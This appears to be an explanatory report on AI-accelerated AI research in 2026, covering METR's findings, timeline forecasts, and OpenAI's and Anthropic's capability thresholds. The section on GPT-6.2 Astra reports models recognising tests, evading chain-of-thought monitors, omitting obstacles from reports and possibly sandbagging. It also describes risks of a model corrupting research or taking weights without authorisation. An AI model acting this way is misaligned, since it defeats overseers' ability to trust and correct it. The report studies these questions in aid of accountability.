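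If the "small increase" at OpenAI was a factor of 1.2, steps 1 to 3 of the argument give an uplift of only about 2 there, even though Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Either AI helps OpenAI's researchers much less than Anthropic's, or at least one company's figures are a poor guide to the effect. Cotra herself agrees that the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

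### Forecasts before and after METR's report

Professional AI forecasters didn't expect a doubling in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's range starts at 1.3 times, the top of his. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he had earlier given about a 6 per cent chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027, the date Anthropic had predicted.

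The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

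Forecasts changed much more after METR's report. Mowshowitz reviews the changes in *Quickly, There's No Time* and reports that Kokotajlo had given about a 4 per cent chance to the kind of acceleration that followed. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now expect that system in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

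Two other prominent forecasts predate the report. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and of forecasters with strong records, asked its experts in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives 2050 as their median date if AGI arrives before 2100.

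| When | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
| May 2026 | Clark | Successor built without people | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
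| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median of 2027 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The group behind the November forecasts named METR's report as the biggest single influence on its new dates, so the forecasts don't independently confirm METR's finding. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or gave AI too much credit for it, many of the new forecasts would be wrong for the same reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements among themselves, so even full access to the evidence doesn't guarantee agreement.

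Mowshowitz found it odd that one report had changed so many minds, since the companies had been describing fast internal progress for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 per cent, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. These odds are closer to Clark's in May than to the AI Futures Project's in November, although the milestones differ slightly.

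Extrapolating AI's share of the work also gives early dates, but they depend on the curve used. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of the year. A straight line through the index's values for February and August 2026, roughly 1 and 26 per cent, reaches 50 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent about a year later. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points reaches 50 per cent in October 2026 and 92 per cent by February 2027. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the last few tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work.

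Ramez Naam thinks these extrapolations rely too much on benchmarks. In November he argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to score them automatically, while real research is messier. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a person would take, grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark trend would predict. This is good evidence against applying those trends directly to real work, but weaker evidence against an acceleration in research, because a laboratory could gain a great deal by running huge numbers of short, well-specified tasks.

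### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some forecasts differ because they describe different events. An automated coder only has to replace software engineers, while a superhuman AI researcher can take over all of AI research. A forecaster who first expected an automated coder in mid-2028 and now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has therefore shortened their timeline by more than the gap between the two dates.

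The word "control" causes similar confusion. Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. *Quickly, There's No Time* also distinguishes between the point after which people can no longer change the outcome and a visible takeover, which might come later, so forecasts of the two aren't interchangeable.

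The largest gap between forecasts must come mostly from different beliefs about how far and how fast the feedback can go, not from different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's standard for white-collar work seems at least as hard to meet, because the AI must dominate even the top experts. Yet the project gives such AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, about two decades before the median date that the institute's experts gave for AGI. Those experts answered before METR's report, and some may since have moved to earlier dates, but that can't account for most of a difference this large.

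Some forecasts also depend on assumptions about what people will decide to do. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a long pause in 2027 could make the date wrong even if the group was right about how quickly AI can improve itself.

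## Thresholds at which development is supposed to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a policy that names a level of capability and calls for slowing down or adding protection once a model reaches it. Before a model moves to the next stage, such as public release, the developer checks whether it has reached that level. If it has, it can't go further until the safeguards are stronger. In the most serious cases, development is supposed to halt.

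A company with a finished model and waiting customers has strong reasons to decide that the model is safe enough, so it helps to set the threshold earlier. Yudkowsky's 2001 safety deadlines followed the same logic, but they depended on events, such as the AI first rewriting itself in machine code, rather than on test results. OpenAI published its first thresholds in December 2023, well before its models came near them, and has described them as a guide for recognising progress and planning its response.

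### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, which apply separately to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up entirely new routes. The table paraphrases the April 2025 definitions for self-improvement.

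| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had gained a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Meet its High standard of security, and sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deployment |
| Critical | Either work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well, and halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

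A laboratory whose rate of progress had doubled, as METR estimates Anthropic's has, could be well past OpenAI's High level and still far from the fivefold speed-up in the Critical definition. That speed-up also has to last. If a laboratory works at five times its 2024 pace for four months before anyone declares the Critical level, it will have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The other route to Critical, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI can recognise one, and nobody has a reliable test of research judgement.

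The High level has a different weakness. Its safeguards are due before deployment, but a model can help build its successor as soon as a company's own staff start using it, even if no customers have access. OpenAI has since added earlier checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model, including from the live internet. It also now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

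The definitions of the thresholds may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Revising it was reasonable, since much of it dated from 2023. But a company that rewrites its thresholds as its models reach them loses some of the benefit of setting them early, unless the new ones are at least as strict.

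### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in that family below High for self-improvement. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had deployed externally, though an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

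Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card, lists five tests of self-improvement. OpenAI assigns the first two to an "initial stage" and the other three to a "secondary stage".

| Test | The model's task |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a kernel for an OpenAI chip that gives the same output as an existing one but runs faster |
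| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a machine learning competition, for ranking against reference solutions |

These tests cover much of what a research engineer does, and OpenAI can score all of them against a known answer or a measurement. None requires the model to choose a research question or decide whether an experiment answers it, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at this kind of work. This omission matters less for the High level, which describes an engineering assistant, than it would for Critical.

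Getting from the scores to the rating is harder. The High level concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, which a benchmark can't measure directly. For example, a model might write excellent kernels when kernels aren't what slows the research down. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company. He calls the rise in the NanoGPT score a huge jump, and wishes OpenAI had looked more closely at where scores fell.

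The different ratings for Astra and Sol also seem to depend on particular skills. The two models scored very similarly on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but differed substantially on several other tests. A threshold based only on that general index could easily have given them the same rating. The difference in rating may have mattered little at launch, because OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to both models.

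OpenAI wants those safeguards to address two dangers specific to research. A model could corrupt work that later decisions rely on, for example by altering evaluation results, adding vulnerabilities to research software or misleading researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but it could weaken the safety measures for future models. A research agent might also obtain credentials or model weights and operate without authorisation. OpenAI's response included more monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during internal training and testing.

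The system card also gives reasons to worry about how well such monitoring and testing will work. The new Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

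A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. Mowshowitz suspects this happened in biology, where OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Other outside results were mixed, so his suspicion is far from proven. For self-improvement, Astra scored well enough to reach High anyway, so deliberate underperformance could only have hidden how far above that level it was.

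### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy concerns the pace of progress, not the skills of a particular model. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects that its overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
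- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read the policy and METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it.

The policy's wording supports Cotra in two ways. Expecting a doubling is enough, even if Anthropic hasn't measured one. A plausible case that AI is the cause is also enough, and METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. A stricter reader could reply that METR's central estimate was 1.9, not 2, and only about 1.7 after subtracting the part METR attributed to other causes. METR also compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher.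 The two readings are close enough that a few more months at the new pace, or a slight further acceleration, would probably settle the matter in Cotra's favour.

The date matters because Anthropic has promised to have certain protections ready by then. Rodriguez describes them as serious, specific steps to make Anthropic's AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. If Cotra is right, these protections are due now. Anthropic could put both in place and keep training at full speed, so this threshold calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't necessarily stop development.

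The threshold is sensibly placed between OpenAI's two levels, at a point where people may still lead most of the research but have half as much time to check each advance. Applying it also does not require deciding whether a system is "fully autonomous". But measuring a rate of progress takes months, whereas a company can test a single model's skills within days.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

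Anthropic argues in periodic risk reports that its models are below a threshold. In February 2026 it argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

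The staff survey was weak, and METR found that Anthropic had also summarised it incorrectly, counting one person's missing answer as a negative one. METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR's own findings in November supported this. In a second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, METR still did not consider the conclusion adequately supported.

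In its next report, in August, Anthropic still did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. One problem was that its best task-based tests were saturated, meaning that models scored close to the maximum. Saturated tests can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

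METR reached a similar verdict on the August report. It accepted that the catastrophic risk was low but found fault with Anthropic's public case for that conclusion. When a threshold is meant to stop development, poor evidence for a correct conclusion is a warning sign, because the same methods could lead to the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

### How far a system can move during an assessment

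Suppose a company freezes a model for an 11-week assessment, as long as METR's at Anthropic, but continues development elsewhere, and suppose capability doubles every four months. Eleven weeks is about 2.5 months, so by the end the newest system is

2^(2.5/4) ≈ 1.5

times as capable as the one under assessment. A finding that the first system was safe may no longer apply to the system the company is using.

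Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July. METR published its findings on 5 November, about 16 weeks after that cutoff. A company may need still more time after the assessment to build the safeguards.

One remedy is to set the threshold low enough that a system can keep improving during the delay without becoming dangerous. The table shows how low the threshold would have to be. The last row covers an 11-week assessment followed by 15 weeks for building safeguards.

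| Total delay | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Threshold, as a share of the dangerous level | Growth if it doubles every two months | Threshold, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | 1.5 times | 65% | 2.4 times | 42% |
| 16 weeks | 1.9 times | 53% | 3.6 times | 28% |
| 26 weeks | 2.8 times | 35% | 7.9 times | 13% |

The faster a self-improving system progresses, the more capability it gains during any delay, so it could outgrow a margin that was adequate when the company chose it. Capability would have to mean something measurable, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, and nobody knows what value would be dangerous. A company therefore can't calculate the right margin, although it can see that the margin should grow as progress speeds up.

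Real models also arrive in steps. METR's data, for instance, included two models that Anthropic finished during the assessment. An assessor who keeps receiving new results loses much less time than one who examines a single frozen model. A company can also act before an assessment is complete. In August, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, and it paused some of its work.

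### Criticisms and the case for imperfect gates

Even perfect tests would not solve the timing problem if the threshold were set in the wrong place. In September, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening and that the company should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company added that the decision to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. This commitment is clear, but it is about full autonomy. Progress at Anthropic doubled with people still in charge, and a company could accelerate much further without breaking such a promise.

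Critics also object that the developer certifies itself. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz points out that it had not. METR's later investigation was a much stronger check, but it was at the company's invitation.

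OpenAI partly accepts this criticism. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that voluntary policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's might eventually need to become widely mandated standards, involving third-party auditors, governments or international bodies. He also favoured coordinated slowdowns when developers need time to build confidence in their safety measures. Outside auditors would add to the delay unless they had continuing access.

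The required safeguards are often undefined too. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so it may write the standard just when it most wants to pass. In OpenAI's defence, a halt is the default, so the rule doesn't allow the company to continue development while it argues about the details.

OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and released them, but limited the versions that refuse fewer cyber requests to a small, separately approved group. The rating led to conditions on the release rather than a permanent stop. This may have been reasonable, but OpenAI has no higher level to test for, as Mowshowitz notes, so once a model is rated Critical, further gains in the same capability don't trigger anything new.

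The best argument for imperfect gates is that they have already slowed some work. In August, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra-related projects also had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept a delay under its own rules. But they followed a security breach and concerns about cyber capabilities and safety standards, so they aren't evidence that a company would stop because a model had become too good at AI research.

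Published thresholds also make it easier to hold a company to account. Anthropic had publicly claimed to be below a defined threshold, so METR had a specific claim to investigate, and Cotra could compare the result with the company's wording. Without the threshold, people would have disagreed about whether a doubling of progress was alarming, and no promised safeguards would have depended on it. But people may treat a rating below the threshold as proof of safety, when it could mean only that the tests were weak or the model was several months old.

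Some California nonprofits want a court to set the limits instead. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported on their complaint against seven legal entities belonging to five groups of developers. The nonprofits are asking the court to bar these entities from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.
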